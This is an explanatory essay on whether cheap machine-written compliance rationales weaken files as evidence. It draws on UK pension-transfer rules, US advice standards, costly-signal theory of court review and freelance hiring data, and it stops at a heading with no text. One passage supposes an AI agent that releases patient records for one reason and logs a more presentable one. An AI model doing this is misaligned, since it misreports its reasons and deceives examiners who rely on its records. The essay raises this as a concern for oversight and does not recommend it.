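# Whether cheap machine-generated rationales weaken compliance records as evidence

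## What a compliance rationale is and how it works as evidence

Firms, clinicians and officials often have to write down why they judged a decision suitable, necessary or fair. A compliance rationale, or rationale for short, is this written statement of reasons, which the decision-maker keeps on file so that someone else can judge the decision later. An examiner is anyone who reads the file for that purpose, such as a regulator, auditor, ombudsman or court. Language models can now write a fluent rationale, fitted to the details of the case, for almost any decision at almost no cost. How much an examiner can still learn from a rationale depends on what examiners could learn from one before language models could write them.

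Pension advice in the United Kingdom provides an example. Some employers offer defined benefit pensions, which promise an income for life. A member can often swap that promise for a lump sum in a personal pension, but then carries the investment risk. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial advice in the UK, described one recommended swap in its guidance *FG21/3 Advising on pension transfers* (2021). The client was about to retire after 30 years with one employer. They budgeted around a regular income, would have felt more comfortable with a guaranteed one, wanted no risk and did not want to keep making investment choices. The firm noted that the client wanted to transfer for "flexibility", did not ask what they meant, and recommended a transfer into low-risk funds. The FCA classed this as poor practice because the file held no evidence that the firm had explored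 the contradiction between the client's stated reason for transferring and their other preferences.

Under the FCA's *COBS 9.4 Suitability reports*, a section of its rulebook, a firm that makes a recommendation about a pension transfer must give the client a report in good time before the transaction. The report must set out the client's needs, explain why the firm concluded that the transaction was suitable given what the client had told it, and explain any possible disadvantages. Guidance in the FCA's *COBS 19.1 Pension transfers, conversions, and opt-outs* adds that the firm should start by assuming that a transfer is unsuitable unless it can "clearly demonstrate, on contemporary evidence" that the transfer is in the client's best interests. Since October 2018 firms have had to write a report even when they advise against a transfer. Godfrey reported in *Suitability reports needed for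 advice against pension transfers* that the FCA wanted customers to have a lasting record of why staying was the better outcome.

Suppose the firm in the FCA's example had given its notes and recommendation to a language model. The model could have supplied the missing paragraph, with an explanation that low-risk funds suit the client's caution and that a personal pension lets the client vary their income as their needs change. This would make the file read better without improving the bad advice.

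### Why some duties depend on written reasons

An examiner can't check suitability with a single measurement, as they could check compliance with a speed limit. The FCA lists factors that a firm should take into account, including how the client intends to use the pension, how they feel about certainty of income, what income they realistically need, and whether they could reach the same goals some other way, but it doesn't assign weights to them. The firm must also calculate what it would cost today to buy the scheme's promised income on the open market, and compare that with the transfer value on offer. The comparison shows roughly what the client would be giving up, but not whether they should give it up. A person with a short life expectancy and other secure income might sensibly accept a transfer value that would be ruinous for somebody else.

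The outcome of a transfer doesn't show whether the advice was sound either, because it also depends on the market. So the examiner has to ask what the adviser knew at the time and how the adviser weighed it, usually years later. Insurers told the FCA that clients typically bring claims seven or more years after the advice. By then nobody remembers the meeting, so the FCA expects firms to keep these records indefinitely and wants the file to hold the research, the meeting notes and any call recordings as well as the finished report.

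Other fields have similar duties. Under the US health privacy rules (HIPAA), a hospital that discloses patient data must, for many purposes, make reasonable efforts to disclose only the minimum necessary. How many pages of a chart an insurer needs depends on the claim. Whether a scan or an operation is clinically appropriate depends on the patient's symptoms, their history and what the clinician has already tried. Fixed rules can handle the extreme cases, such as a rule against sending psychotherapy notes with a routine bill. The cases in between require judgment, and a written reason is often the only record of it.

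### Reasonable basis

Examiners hold such a judgment to a standard often called reasonable basis, which requires adequate knowledge of the case and a defensible judgment about it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) *Staff Bulletin* on care obligations, issued in April 2023, explains what this means for brokers and investment advisers. They must understand the product's potential risks, rewards and costs, as well as the particular investor's circumstances, including income, debts, age, tax status, time horizon and risk tolerance. Based on both, and after considering reasonably available alternatives, they must have a reasonable basis to conclude that the advice is in the investor's best interest. The FCA's *COBS 9* (2024) uses similar wording in the UK, requiring a firm to learn the essential facts about the client and to have "a reasonable basis for believing" that the transaction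 meets the client's objectives and that the client can bear the financial risk.

In the SEC staff's account, the test is objective and depends on the facts and circumstances when the professional gave the advice, so a sincere belief isn't enough. The staff also want the comparison of alternatives to begin early, rather than as "a retroactive exercise" once the professional has decided.

Reasonable basis is therefore a property of the decision, and the rationale is evidence about whether the decision has it. An adviser may think hard and advise well without writing anything down, or may file an excellent report for a product chosen for its commission.

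US law reflects this separation in a way that the UK pension rules do not. When the SEC adopted *Regulation Best Interest* (2019), its conduct standard for brokers, it encouraged them to record the basis for their recommendations, especially for complex, risky or expensive products and for big decisions such as moving retirement savings out of an employer's plan (a rollover). It did not require these records. SEC staff went a little further in their *Staff Bulletin* (2022) on account recommendations, warning that a firm that doesn't document the basis for certain recommendations may find it difficult to demonstrate that it complied, but staff bulletins have no legal force. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, gathered these statements in *Regulatory Notice 23-20* and added no requirement of its own.

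US brokers must keep mostly raw material. The SEC staff list rules that require a broker to preserve its business communications and to record the information it collects from and provides to each retail customer. Written reasons are required in a narrower setting. The Department of Labor, which oversees workplace retirement plans, offers an exemption (PTE 2020-02) that lets firms earn otherwise prohibited fees on retirement advice. As adopted in 2020, the exemption requires firms that rely on it to document the specific reasons why a rollover is in the investor's best interest.

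Regulators treat the labour of writing rationales as a cost to impose sparingly. The SEC declined to make brokers disclose to customers the basis for each recommendation, partly because this "could involve significant costs" and partly because the text would in many cases repeat standard disclosures. In December 2026 the FCA published *PS26/27* (2026), its final rules to make it easier for firms to offer advice of limited scope. The rules take effect on 2 June 2027 and, according to COVER's *FCA limited scope advice to launch in 2027* (2026), bring simpler suitability rules and "more proportionate assessments and reports". Rachel Vahey of the investment platform AJ Bell, quoted in Investment International's *FCA unveils limited scope advice reforms*, wondered whether cutting some paperwork would be enough to make less profitable clients worth serving.

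The worry about machine-generated rationales (rationales written by a language model) is that the labour people put into writing rationales was itself some evidence, though nobody wrote this into the rules because nobody needed to. If that labour is only an expense, then software that does the writing for free is purely a gain, and more people get advice.

### Evidential value as a likelihood ratio

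The evidential value of a rationale is how far reading it should change an examiner's belief that the decision was sound. A likelihood ratio puts a number on this. Take the share of sound decisions that come with a convincing rationale and divide it by the share of unsound decisions that come with one. Bayes' rule then gives the update:

odds after reading = odds before reading × likelihood ratio

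The numbers in this example are illustrative; nobody has measured them. Suppose an examiner thinks, before opening a file, that there is an 80% chance the decision was sound, or odds of 4 to 1. Suppose also that 90% of sound decisions and 30% of unsound ones carry a convincing rationale. A convincing rationale is then three times as likely if the decision was sound (90/30 = 3), so finding one raises the odds to 12 to 1, or about 92%.

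If language models write the rationales and the shares rise to 98% and 93%, the ratio falls to about 1.05. Reading the file then moves the odds from 4 to 1 to about 4.2 to 1, which raises the examiner's belief from 80% to roughly 81%.

The lack of a convincing rationale is also evidence. In the first case, 10% of sound decisions and 70% of unsound ones lack one, a ratio of 1/7, so the probability that a decision is sound drops from 80% to about 36%. In the second case, the shares are 2% and 7%, the ratio is 2/7, and the probability drops from 80% to about 53%. The table also gives the counts for 1,000 files, of which 800 record sound decisions and 200 record unsound ones.

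| Illustrative figures | People write | Machines write |
|---|---|---|
| Sound decisions with a convincing rationale | 90% | 98% |
| Unsound decisions with a convincing rationale | 30% | 93% |
| Belief after reading a convincing rationale (from 80%) | 92% | 81% |
| Belief after finding none (from 80%) | 36% | 53% |
| Files without a convincing rationale, per 1,000 | 220 | 30 |
| Unsound decisions among those files, out of 200 | 140 | 14 |

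The last two rows probably matter most to a regulator with a small staff. In the first column, an examiner who pulls only the badly reasoned files reads 220 of them and catches 140 of the 200 unsound decisions. In the second column, the examiner catches only 14 this way. The other 186 are among the 970 files that read well, and the examiner would do about as well by drawing from those files at random.

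Machine-generated rationales also reduce the number of sound decisions that come under suspicion. In the first column, 80 sound decisions come under suspicion because the adviser wrote badly or ran out of time, compared with only 16 in the second. Advisers who give good advice but dislike paperwork therefore have good reason to welcome machine-generated rationales.

Making rationales easier to produce doesn't by itself lower the ratio, either. If models raised the sound share to 98% and left the unsound share at 30%, the ratio would rise slightly, to about 3.3, and the record would be better evidence than before. The argument that machine-generated rationales weaken the record therefore depends on the further claim that they help bad decisions more than good ones. This is likely, because in the example the sound share can rise by only 10 points while the unsound share can rise by 70. But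 it depends on how models and the people who use them behave, and evidence could count against it. For example, a model that refused to argue for a transfer contradicted by the client's own notes would keep the unsound share down.

Regulators already discount some reasons in a way that fits this arithmetic. The SEC has cautioned brokers not to base a rollover recommendation on the new account having "more investment options". The FCA similarly says that a client's wish for wider investment choice should not count as a sufficient reason to recommend a personal pension over the default fund of a workplace scheme the client could join. Nearly every personal account offers more choice than a workplace default, so a firm can give this reason for good and bad advice alike. Its likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and even when it is true it does not help an examiner tell good advice from bad.

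Whether a rationale is "convincing" in the example depends on how the examiner reads it. One firm that the FCA held up as good practice aims to write reports that let an independent reviewer judge suitability without opening any other document. That standard is demanding for a human author who knows the client, and probably useful. It is also the standard that a language model can meet most easily, because the reviewer sees only the text. An examiner who compares the report with the call recording is applying a different test, which has its own pair of percentages.

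### Four ways a rationale can inform

A convincing rationale could be more common among sound decisions for several reasons, and they don't all depend on who does the writing.

- Effort: a specific, coherent account takes time to write, and it may take more time when the case is weak, so its existence tells the reader something (economists model this as a costly signal).
- Forced thinking: a person who has to set out reasons may notice a gap in them and change the decision before it takes effect.
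- Liability: an author who signs a false or reckless statement can later pay for it, which discourages people from signing what they don't believe.
- Checkable facts: the text names particulars, such as a transfer value or a date of birth, that an examiner can compare with other records.

These affect different parts of the calculation. Effort and liability hold down the share of unsound decisions that come with a good rationale. Forced thinking mainly raises the 80% figure by making more decisions sound to begin with, so it would be useful even if no examiner ever opened the file. Checkable facts can help an examiner a good deal, but they do little unless the examiner checks them. In the FCA's pension file, the recorded facts about the client discredited the stated reason.

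### Drafting for a person and recording for itself

A language model can produce a rationale in two different situations. In the first, a person makes the decision and the model drafts the reasons. For example, an adviser decides on a transfer, gives the model the client's details and the recommendation, and signs the draft. The model has only the information the adviser gave it. If the adviser's real motive was the fee, the draft will not mention it, and the adviser may never have had to think about the reasons they signed. But an examiner can still ask the adviser what the client said about flexibility and check whether the answer matches the rationale.

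In the other case, the decision-maker is itself an agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions rather than only answering questions. For example, an agent that handles requests for patient records might select the pages, release them and log a sentence on why those pages were necessary. No adviser with a private motive or a memory of the meeting wrote that sentence. The examiner needs to know whether the rationale is faithful, that is, whether it states the considerations that actually produced the decision. The system may have released the pages for one reason and generated a more presentable one for the log.

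Much real use will fall between these positions, with a model proposing both the recommendation and the reasons and a person approving them. The FCA already lets one person prepare pension transfer advice and another check it, provided that a qualified specialist confirms in writing that they agree with it. When asked whether a professional may rely solely on the firm's own review of an approved list of investments, the SEC staff answered that professionals remain responsible for personally understanding what they recommend. The staff were writing about reliance on colleagues. If the same answer applied to software, an adviser who approved a machine's recommendation without understanding it would have no reasonable basis for it, however good the rationale on file.

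## Why a costly explanation can inform a reader who cannot check it

Effort is the oddest of the four ways a rationale can inform an examiner, because it can inform one who doesn't understand the rationale at all. A reader who can't follow a thousand pages of toxicology can still see that they took a lot of work, and can ask why anyone would do that much work for a proposal they thought worthless.

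*A Costly Signaling Theory of Hard Look Review* (Stephenson 2006) develops this idea into a theory of how US courts review federal agencies. The theory predates language models and depends on explanations being expensive to produce, so it is useful for working out what a reader loses when explanations become cheap.

### Judges who can't do the science

Federal agencies write rules on technical matters, such as how much lead a factory worker may breathe in. Companies and unions that object can sue, and a court must then decide whether the agency acted arbitrarily. Most federal judges are lawyers with little training in science or economics. They ask whether the agency has explained a lead limit well enough, rather than deciding for themselves whether it is correct. Lawyers call this "hard look" review.

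In *United Steelworkers v. Marshall* (1980), a court upheld a lead limit set by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) after remarking on the agency's "extremely detailed" summaries of the evidence. In *AFL-CIO v. OSHA* (1992), another court threw out limits for 428 workplace contaminants. It said that for most of them, OSHA had cited a few studies and then picked a number without explaining why the studies led to it. The judges accepted that OSHA lacked the resources to analyse every substance in detail, but said the law still required it to.

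Defenders of hard look review think it makes agencies reason carefully. Critics answer that judges can't tell good technical reasoning from bad, and that agency lawyers can assemble a respectable record for whatever the agency has already decided. They also object to the burden. Thomas McGarity, a law professor whom Stephenson quotes, thought that going through the record and drafting the preambles (the published explanations of a rule) might be the most time-consuming part of ordinary rulemaking. On this view, courts place a heavy burden on agencies and learn nothing from it.

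For the sake of argument, Stephenson grants critics that judges understand nothing in the record and that staff can rationalise any decision. He argues that the record is still useful because it is expensive to produce.

### What a court can infer from effort

Stephenson's theory has two assumptions. The first is that the agency's interests and the court's are positively correlated, so a rule the agency values highly is more likely to be one the court would approve if it knew all the facts. They can disagree about how many lives justify a given cost, provided both want to save lives. The second is that the visible quality of an explanation, meaning surface features such as polish, detail, thoroughness and length, roughly tracks the resources the agency spent on it. A judge only needs to distinguish the product of thousands of skilled hours from something interns hastily wrote in two days,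 without knowing the exact amount the agency spent.

Suppose OSHA is considering a rule that will save between 0 and 20 lives a year, with every number equally likely. OSHA knows the true number and thinks the rule worthwhile if it saves more than 12. The court doesn't know the number and will uphold the rule only if it expects at least 18. If OSHA adopts the rule, the court can infer that the number is between 12 and 20. The average is 16, which is too low. Now suppose OSHA also files a record that takes as much effort as it would put in to save four more lives. It would do this only if the rule saved at least 16. The court's estimate then rises to 18, so it upholds the rule without understanding the record.

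The standard reference on costly signals is Michael Spence's 1973 paper on job markets. *Generative AI & Two Forms of Decoupling* (Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour, 2026) describes such a signal as an artifact that informs because it costs more to produce for people who lack the underlying trait. OSHA's record, by contrast, costs the same whatever the rule is worth, but an agency with a valuable rule gains more from filing it. A difference in either cost or gain is enough to make the signal informative. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026), a model of scientific peer review, gives the general condition that the net return from the act must differ between those who have the quality and those who don't.

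When the difference is large enough, good and bad cases produce different signals, which economists call a separating outcome. In a pooling outcome, they produce the same signal, so the likelihood ratio described earlier is 1 and the reader learns nothing from the signal.

Critics say that hard look review deters agencies from making rules. Stephenson replies that this may be its purpose, since the rules an agency drops are those it didn't value enough to defend. He also predicts that an agency gains no lasting advantage from getting better at writing records, because judges will expect better records once they notice that the agency can produce good ones easily.

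Stephenson's remarks on search warrants come closest to the case of text that takes little effort to produce. US magistrates approve almost all police applications for warrants, often after a cursory look, yet the searches usually succeed. One explanation is that applying is a nuisance, so officers do it only when they expect to find something. Some jurisdictions let officers apply by telephone, which is less of a nuisance. Stephenson predicts that magistrates there will grant applications less readily, or will restore some of the burden by questioning officers more closely.

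He did not test this, and he notes that a test would be hard because places that adopt telephone warrants may differ in other ways. He also concedes that judges and officials don't describe hard look review as signalling. He answers that people can respond sensibly to visible commitment without having a theory of it. That is plausible, but the theory still lacks direct evidence. I would treat it as an account of what effort *could* convey, which is enough for asking what would stop effort from conveying it.

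### Informed and uninformed agencies

In the example above, OSHA always knows how many lives the rule will save. The formal model in the article's appendix drops this assumption and allows for both informed agencies, which know the benefit of their rule, and uninformed ones, which know only the expected benefit, µ. An agency can leave things as they are at no cost. If it acts, it files an explanation of quality s, and the court sees s and either upholds the rule or strikes it down.

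An informed agency needs s units of effort to write an explanation of quality s. An uninformed agency needs (1 + t)s. Stephenson calls t the "ignorance tax", the extra work of sounding knowledgeable about something the agency hasn't studied. Ignorance doesn't make writing harder if t is zero, but if t is infinite, only an informed agency can write a good explanation.

Suppose the court upholds any rule whose explanation has at least quality s. An uninformed agency compares what it expects to gain, µ, with what it would have to pay. It stays out when

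(1 + t)s ≥ µ, or equivalently s ≥ µ/(1 + t).

Once the required quality reaches µ/(1 + t), every agency that acts is informed. Informed agencies act only when the benefit of their rule exceeds s. So a court that receives a good enough record learns that the agency knew the benefit and that the benefit was larger than s. If the court requires lower quality, uninformed agencies file too, and the court receives records from both kinds of agency.

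If the court would accept the average rule, it can approve every rule without demanding a record. The effort behind an explanation therefore only matters to a reader who starts out doubtful. Examiners of pension transfers start out doubtful because the FCA presumes in its guidance that a transfer is unsuitable.

### What cheap text does to the threshold

These numbers are illustrative and don't come from Stephenson. Rules again save between 0 and 20 lives, so µ is 10. Half of all agencies are informed, and the court wants the rules it upholds to save at least 12 lives on average. Writing costs an uninformed agency twice as much as it costs an informed one, so t is 1 and the threshold is 10/2 = 5.

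An explanation of quality 5 would take an uninformed agency 10 units of effort for an expected gain of 10, so the agency doesn't act. The same explanation takes an informed agency 5 units, so that agency acts if its rule saves more than 5 lives. The rules that reach the court save 12.5 lives on average, and the court upholds them.

Suppose that language models cut everyone's writing costs to a tenth. Quality s then costs an informed agency 0.1s and an uninformed one 0.2s, and the threshold rises to 10/0.2 = 50. If the court raises its demand from 5 to 50, an informed agency still spends 5 and an uninformed one would still have to spend 10. The same rules get through, so the court learns as much as before, but the explanations are ten times as elaborate and the judges have more to read.

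This only works if quality can rise that far. Beyond some point, readers probably can't see any improvement in polish and detail. If quality can't exceed 20, the best possible record costs an uninformed agency only 4, so it will always file one. For an informed agency it costs 2, so the agency acts whenever its rule saves more than 2 lives. The rules that reach the court then save about 10.5 lives on average. A court that wants an average of at least 12 should refuse them all, including those that would save 20, because it can't ask for a stronger record.

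The outcome is worse until the court notices the change. A record of quality 5 now costs an uninformed agency 1, so if the court still asks for that quality, every uninformed agency files. The true average then falls to about 10.1, but the court still believes it is 12.5.

If writing costs return to their original level and t falls to zero, ignorance no longer makes writing harder, and the threshold becomes 10/1 = 10. An uninformed agency does not act, because its expected benefit of 10 would only equal its cost of 10. An informed agency acts only if its rule saves more than 10 lives, and the average rises to 15.

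| Illustrative case | Required quality | Informed agency pays | Uninformed agency would pay | Average lives saved by rules that reach the court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cost, t = 1 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 12.5 |
| A tenth of the cost, t = 1, no ceiling | 50 | 5 | 10 | 12.5 |
| A tenth of the cost, t = 1, ceiling of 20 | 20 | 2 | 4 | 10.5 |
| Full cost, t = 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| A tenth of the cost, t = 0, ceiling of 20 | 20 | 2 | 2 | 10.5 |

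The fourth row is an improvement for this court, but it burdens informed agencies, which must now spend 10 instead of 5 to show that they are informed, and which abandon any rule worth between 5 and 10. The source of the court's information has also changed. When t was 1, uninformed agencies stayed out partly because they found the writing harder. When t is 0, they stay out only because they expect to gain less than the best informed agencies do, so the court is relying entirely on how much agencies are willing to spend.

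Easily produced text can weaken an explanation as evidence in two ways, and either can happen without the other. Writing may take less work for everyone, or an ignorant author may no longer need extra work to sound informed. A faster typist causes only the first problem, and the reader can respond by asking for more, at least until the explanation can't get any better. A ghostwriter who knows the subject but charges by the hour causes only the second. Writing is still expensive, but an ignorant author pays no more than an informed one, and asking for more pages won't restore the difference. Language models plausibly cause some of both problems.

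In the model in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026), AI saves the weaker type of sender more per unit of output than it saves the stronger type, so the weaker type starts using AI no later than the stronger one. This result is consistent with a falling t but doesn't establish it, because cutting both costs to a tenth also saves the uninformed agency more (1.8 per unit, against 0.9 for the informed one) and leaves t unchanged.

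### Advisers and commission

Before applying this to compliance files, we have to ask whether a decision-maker who is willing to spend more on a rationale is likely to have made a better decision. That is a reasonable assumption about an agency that wants to save lives, but it may not be about an adviser who earns a commission.

Stephenson considers agencies with motives that the court regards as irrelevant, such as pleasing political allies. In his example, a rule saves between 0 and 20 lives and brings OSHA a political benefit that it values at between 0 and 20 lives. OSHA acts if the combined benefit exceeds 10 lives, but the court wants the rule to save at least 15. If OSHA also spends the equivalent of 10 lives on its record, the combined benefit must be at least 20 for the rule to be worthwhile to OSHA. Stephenson concludes that the court should then expect the rule to save 15 lives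 and uphold it.

I think his estimate is too high. He treats every total from 20 to 40 as equally likely, but if the two benefits vary independently, totals near 20 are much more likely than totals near 40. The expected number of lives is then about 13.3, and OSHA would have to spend 15 to raise it to 15. Effort still raises the court's estimate, as he concludes, but an irrelevant motive makes each unit of effort weaker evidence.

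Stephenson accepts that the argument fails if the agency cares only about things the court considers irrelevant. An adviser could come close to that. Suppose one product suits most clients and pays the adviser £1,000, while another pays £3,000 because it charges clients more. If a convincing report costs £500 to write, the adviser will write one for either product. If it costs £2,000, the adviser will write one only for the worse product, and an examiner who took effort as a good sign would be systematically wrong. These figures are invented, and many advisers care about their clients and reputations as well as their fees. Still, the correlation that Stephenson needs is much less safe to assume here than for a safety regulator. An examiner who knows the commission can allow for some of this, but only if the client's interest also affects how much the adviser is willing to spend.

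The reporting rules differ too. In Stephenson's model, an agency writes a record only when it acts, so a record that took effort to write shows that the agency wanted to act. British pension advisers have to write a report whether or not they recommend the transfer, so only a report that took more effort than usual could show much about whether the adviser believed in it.

The remaining factor is t. Suppose an adviser gains 10 from a sale, whether or not it helps the client, and t is 1. If the examiner demands quality 5, an adviser who interviewed the client properly can write the report with effort worth 5, and does. An adviser who skipped the interview would need effort worth 10, which would cancel the gain, and so gives up. The report therefore shows the examiner who did the interview, even though neither adviser cares about the client. If t is 0, the report takes both advisers the same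 effort. Both write it if that effort is worth less than 10, and neither does if it is worth 10 or more, so no standard the examiner sets can separate them. Where commission drives effort, then, most of what the examiner can learn from that effort may depend on t.

For a suitability report, t includes the extra effort of writing without having interviewed the client. An adviser who has spent two hours with a client can write from notes, but one who hasn't must either stay vague or invent consistent details. A language model makes the invention easy, since it can write about a client's feelings on guaranteed income as fluently without an interview as with one. Part of t may remain where the details can be checked, or where penalties for false statements make invention risky even when the writing takes little effort.

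Even a large t shows only that the adviser knew the client, which is half of a reasonable basis. An adviser can know a client well and still recommend the wrong product. In Stephenson's model, writing an explanation takes every informed agency the same effort, whatever it has learned. He suggests a possible extension in which the effort would grow with the gap between what the agency found and what it claims. In compliance, a transfer that contradicts the client's stated preferences would then be harder to defend in writing than one that fits them. That was probably true when a person had to write the defense. A language model that can produce either defense with equal ease removes that difference as well.

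### Asking for more

Separation can survive cheap text, as it did in the case with a required quality of 50. *AI and the Market for Signals* (Cetemen and Ozdenoren, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a much richer model. Workers differ in ability, which only they know, and submit work to employers. They can also buy AI output and submit it as their own, and employers can't tell the difference. In the version closest to compliance, workers can't sell their output elsewhere, just as there is no market for spare suitability reports.

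This version of the model always has an equilibrium in which employers correctly identify every worker's ability. Weaker workers buy AI output, so stronger workers have to submit more to distinguish themselves. Unless AI output is very cheap, the most able workers end up working harder than they did before AI.

This is a serious reply to anyone who thinks AI makes written signals worthless, but I doubt it would give an examiner of compliance files much reassurance.

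Cetemen and Ozdenoren focus on the separating equilibrium, but there are others in which some workers pool. Separation is also fragile among workers who buy AI output, because each extra unit raises their pay by exactly what it costs. They lose nothing by submitting more, yet the equilibrium requires each of them to submit the amount that matches their ability. Cetemen and Ozdenoren defend their focus on this equilibrium by showing that a small difference in how well workers of different ability use AI is enough to select it. That difference resembles a small positive t in Stephenson's terms, and a positive t is one of the things in doubt.

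Workers in the model can also submit as much as they like. As AI output gets cheaper, the volume of submissions grows without limit, while total spending on it stays bounded. A firm's file would become unreadable if it grew like that. Employers in the model also pay a little more for each extra unit, so they adjust automatically as volume rises, whereas an examiner who passes or fails a file has to decide to raise the standard.

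Where submitted work has value only as a signal, effort collapses as the price of AI output approaches zero. Apart from a common starting wage, every worker ends up with what the least able worker gets. Employers can still tell the workers apart, but the able ones have used up their whole advantage proving their ability. Compliance text has some value in itself because clients read some of it, but much of it is produced mainly to be kept on file, and its price is already low.

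Longer files also take more time to read. Achim studies a journal editor who separates strong researchers from weak ones by demanding more ambitious papers, which reviewers then have to check. As papers become easier to produce, the editor has to demand more to separate them as well as before. Achim shows that the reviewing time needed eventually exceeds any finite limit. A regulator with a small staff would reach its limit early.

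According to *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, a stronger type can separate itself from a weaker one at lower cost with hard evidence than with produced text, when both impose the same cost on the weaker type. For example, an adviser who really did discuss guaranteed income with a client might find it easier to supply the call recording than to write a better explanation than a competitor's language model.

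### When effort and thinking come apart

In the argument so far, the explanation matters only because it is expensive to write, so publicly burning the same amount of money would work as well. Stephenson admits that his theory doesn't fully explain why agencies signal with records rather than in some other way. The traditional defence of hard look review is instead that explaining a rule makes the agency think about it.

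When explaining a rule took months of staff time, nobody had to choose between these accounts, because staff did their thinking in the same months that made the explanation expensive. Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour use hard look review as an example of what happens when that stops being true. They call it first-order decoupling when someone can produce a text without the human work it used to require. Second-order decoupling follows when this separates purposes that the text used to serve together, so that people who relied on it for different reasons find that they disagree about what it was for.

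They describe three such purposes. Writing can be evidence of something hidden, such as knowledge or commitment. It can shape the writer, as when giving reasons makes a judge deliberate. It can also help give a document its status, just as a statute is only a statute if the legislature passes it by the proper procedure. The first two correspond to effort and forced thinking in the earlier account of rationales. Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour place their work in a growing literature that includes a 2025 paper by Zachary Wojtowicz and Simon DeDeo, *Undermining Mental Proof: How AI Can Make Cooperation Harder by Making Thinking Easier*.

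They add that the evidence can weaken even when nobody has used AI. In the earlier numbers, a quality 5 record written by hand still costs the agency 5. But if the court can't tell how the record was written, and knows a machine could have produced it for 0.5, it can't safely give the agency credit for more than 0.5. Careful writers therefore lose credit as soon as the tool exists. Researchers have since measured a loss of signal value in job applications.

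In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates US telecoms, asked for public comments on its net neutrality rules and received millions of automated ones. The automation was mostly a nuisance for staff looking for arguments in the comments, but it destroyed any evidence the comments gave that citizens cared enough to write.

The same question arises when an agency drafts its own explanations with a language model. In 1992, OSHA didn't have the resources to discuss each of the 428 contaminants in detail. With a language model, it could probably produce 428 fluent discussions in days, each citing studies and connecting them to the chosen limit. Those discussions might satisfy a court that looks for the explanation missing from the original rule. If they were accurate, the public might even be better off, because OSHA could regulate hazards it previously lacked the staff to address.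 But a court that can't check the toxicology would learn very little from them about whether OSHA had studied the substances or how much it valued the limits.

Courts could also look for other signs of commitment. Stephenson mentions that an agency can signal by spending political capital on a rule, for example by promoting it heavily in public. A public campaign would show the court that the agency cared about its 428 limits, but the agency could run one without anyone on its staff working through the evidence for a single substance. Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour use Stephenson's suggestion as an example of a repair that saves one purpose and drops another. They expect institutions to favour such repairs because people who read and judge documents notice at once when they can no longer rely on them, while the loss of careful thinking is slower and harder to see.

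## What happened to job applications when tailored writing became free

Hiring offers the clearest measurements found so far of how much readers could learn from a piece of writing before and after language models. Nobody appears to have measured this for compliance files, so job applications can only serve as an analogy. An applicant knows how closely they read the job advertisement and the employer doesn't, just as an adviser knows how carefully they interviewed a client and the examiner doesn't. In both cases, writing about the details of the job or client used to take time, and probably took longer for someone who had skipped the reading or the interview.

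### What employers paid for a tailored proposal

Freelancer.com is an online marketplace where employers post short jobs and freelancers reply with a price and a brief written proposal. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, with budgets of $30 to $250, and the 2.7 million applications they attracted. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and in April 2023 the platform added its own AI tool, which writes a proposal at one click from the job description and the freelancer's profile. Employers couldn't see who had used the tool.

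To measure tailoring, Galdin and Silbert had a language model mark proposals on nine questions, each worth 0, 1 or 2 points. Five concern the particular job, such as whether the writer has read the details and understands how complex the task is. The other four cover qualities a writer could show without addressing those details, such as relevant experience and correct English. The job-specific marks count double, but they drop to zero if the text is at least 96% the same as another proposal by the same person. The total runs from 0 to 18. In a small check, the model's marks matched a human reader's at least as closely as two human readers' marks matched each other.

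Before ChatGPT, raising a proposal's score by one standard deviation improved a freelancer's chances of being hired as much as cutting their bid by about $26, when the average bid was $149. Employers were willing to pay for a proposal's job-specific qualities, but Galdin and Silbert could not distinguish the value of its generic qualities from zero.

An employer who wants a website has no use for the proposal itself, so employers must have used it to learn something about the freelancer. The platform recorded how long each freelancer took between opening the job post and applying, which was about a minute and a half on average. When the same freelancer took longer, the proposal was usually more tailored. Among freelancers who got the job, each extra point of tailoring was associated with a 1.6 percentage point higher chance of finishing it with a five-star rating, after allowing for price,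 reputation and country. About 41% of that link disappeared once Galdin and Silbert also allowed for the time spent. This suggests that tailoring was partly a sign of time spent on the application, and that people who spent that time tended to do the job well.

These ratings exist only for people who got the job. Galdin and Silbert argue that this makes the link look weaker than it was, since an employer who picked someone with a poor proposal probably had another good reason to hire them. A minute or two of reading and writing was enough to make a proposal informative. A written signal can therefore work without much effort, and software can undermine it by saving only a little labour.

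### What changed after ChatGPT

| Galdin and Silbert's coding jobs | Before ChatGPT | From late March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average tailoring score, out of 18 | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Standard deviation of the score | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| Price cut worth as much as one standard deviation more tailoring | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Higher chance of a five-star finish per extra point of tailoring | 1.6 points | 0.3 points (not distinguishable from zero) |
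| Higher chance of a five-star finish when time spent doubles | 3.5 points | 3.2 points |

Proposals' tailoring scores varied more than before, so employers could still see which ones were better tailored, but the scores no longer helped predict who would do the job well. Time spent on the application still predicted this almost as well as before. Careful freelancers were still the better choice, but employers could no longer identify them by reading their proposals. The equivalent in compliance would be that advisers who interview clients properly still give better advice, but their reports no longer distinguish them from other advisers.

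The change was greatest among proposals written with the platform's tool. They scored 11.9 on average, and those that took longer scored lower. This negative effect shrinks by about two thirds when comparing proposals by the same person, so part of it reflects who was using the tool. A likely explanation, which Galdin and Silbert's figures fit but don't test, is that the tool has already worked the job description into its draft. A freelancer who sends the draft immediately gets a high score for a few seconds' work, while one who rewrites it can hardly raise the score and may lower it by cutting sentences that merely echo the job post.

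Galdin and Silbert also built a model of the market to estimate what would happen if employers could learn nothing from proposals. In the simulation, employers hire freelancers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those from the bottom fifth 14% more often. More able freelancers tend to need higher pay, so they lose out when they can compete only on price. Wages fall by 5%, which leaves employers slightly better off despite weaker hires. They estimated the model on data from before ChatGPT and assumed employers learned nothing from proposals, whereas employers in the real market still gave proposals some weight in 2024.

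### A tool that only some freelancers could use

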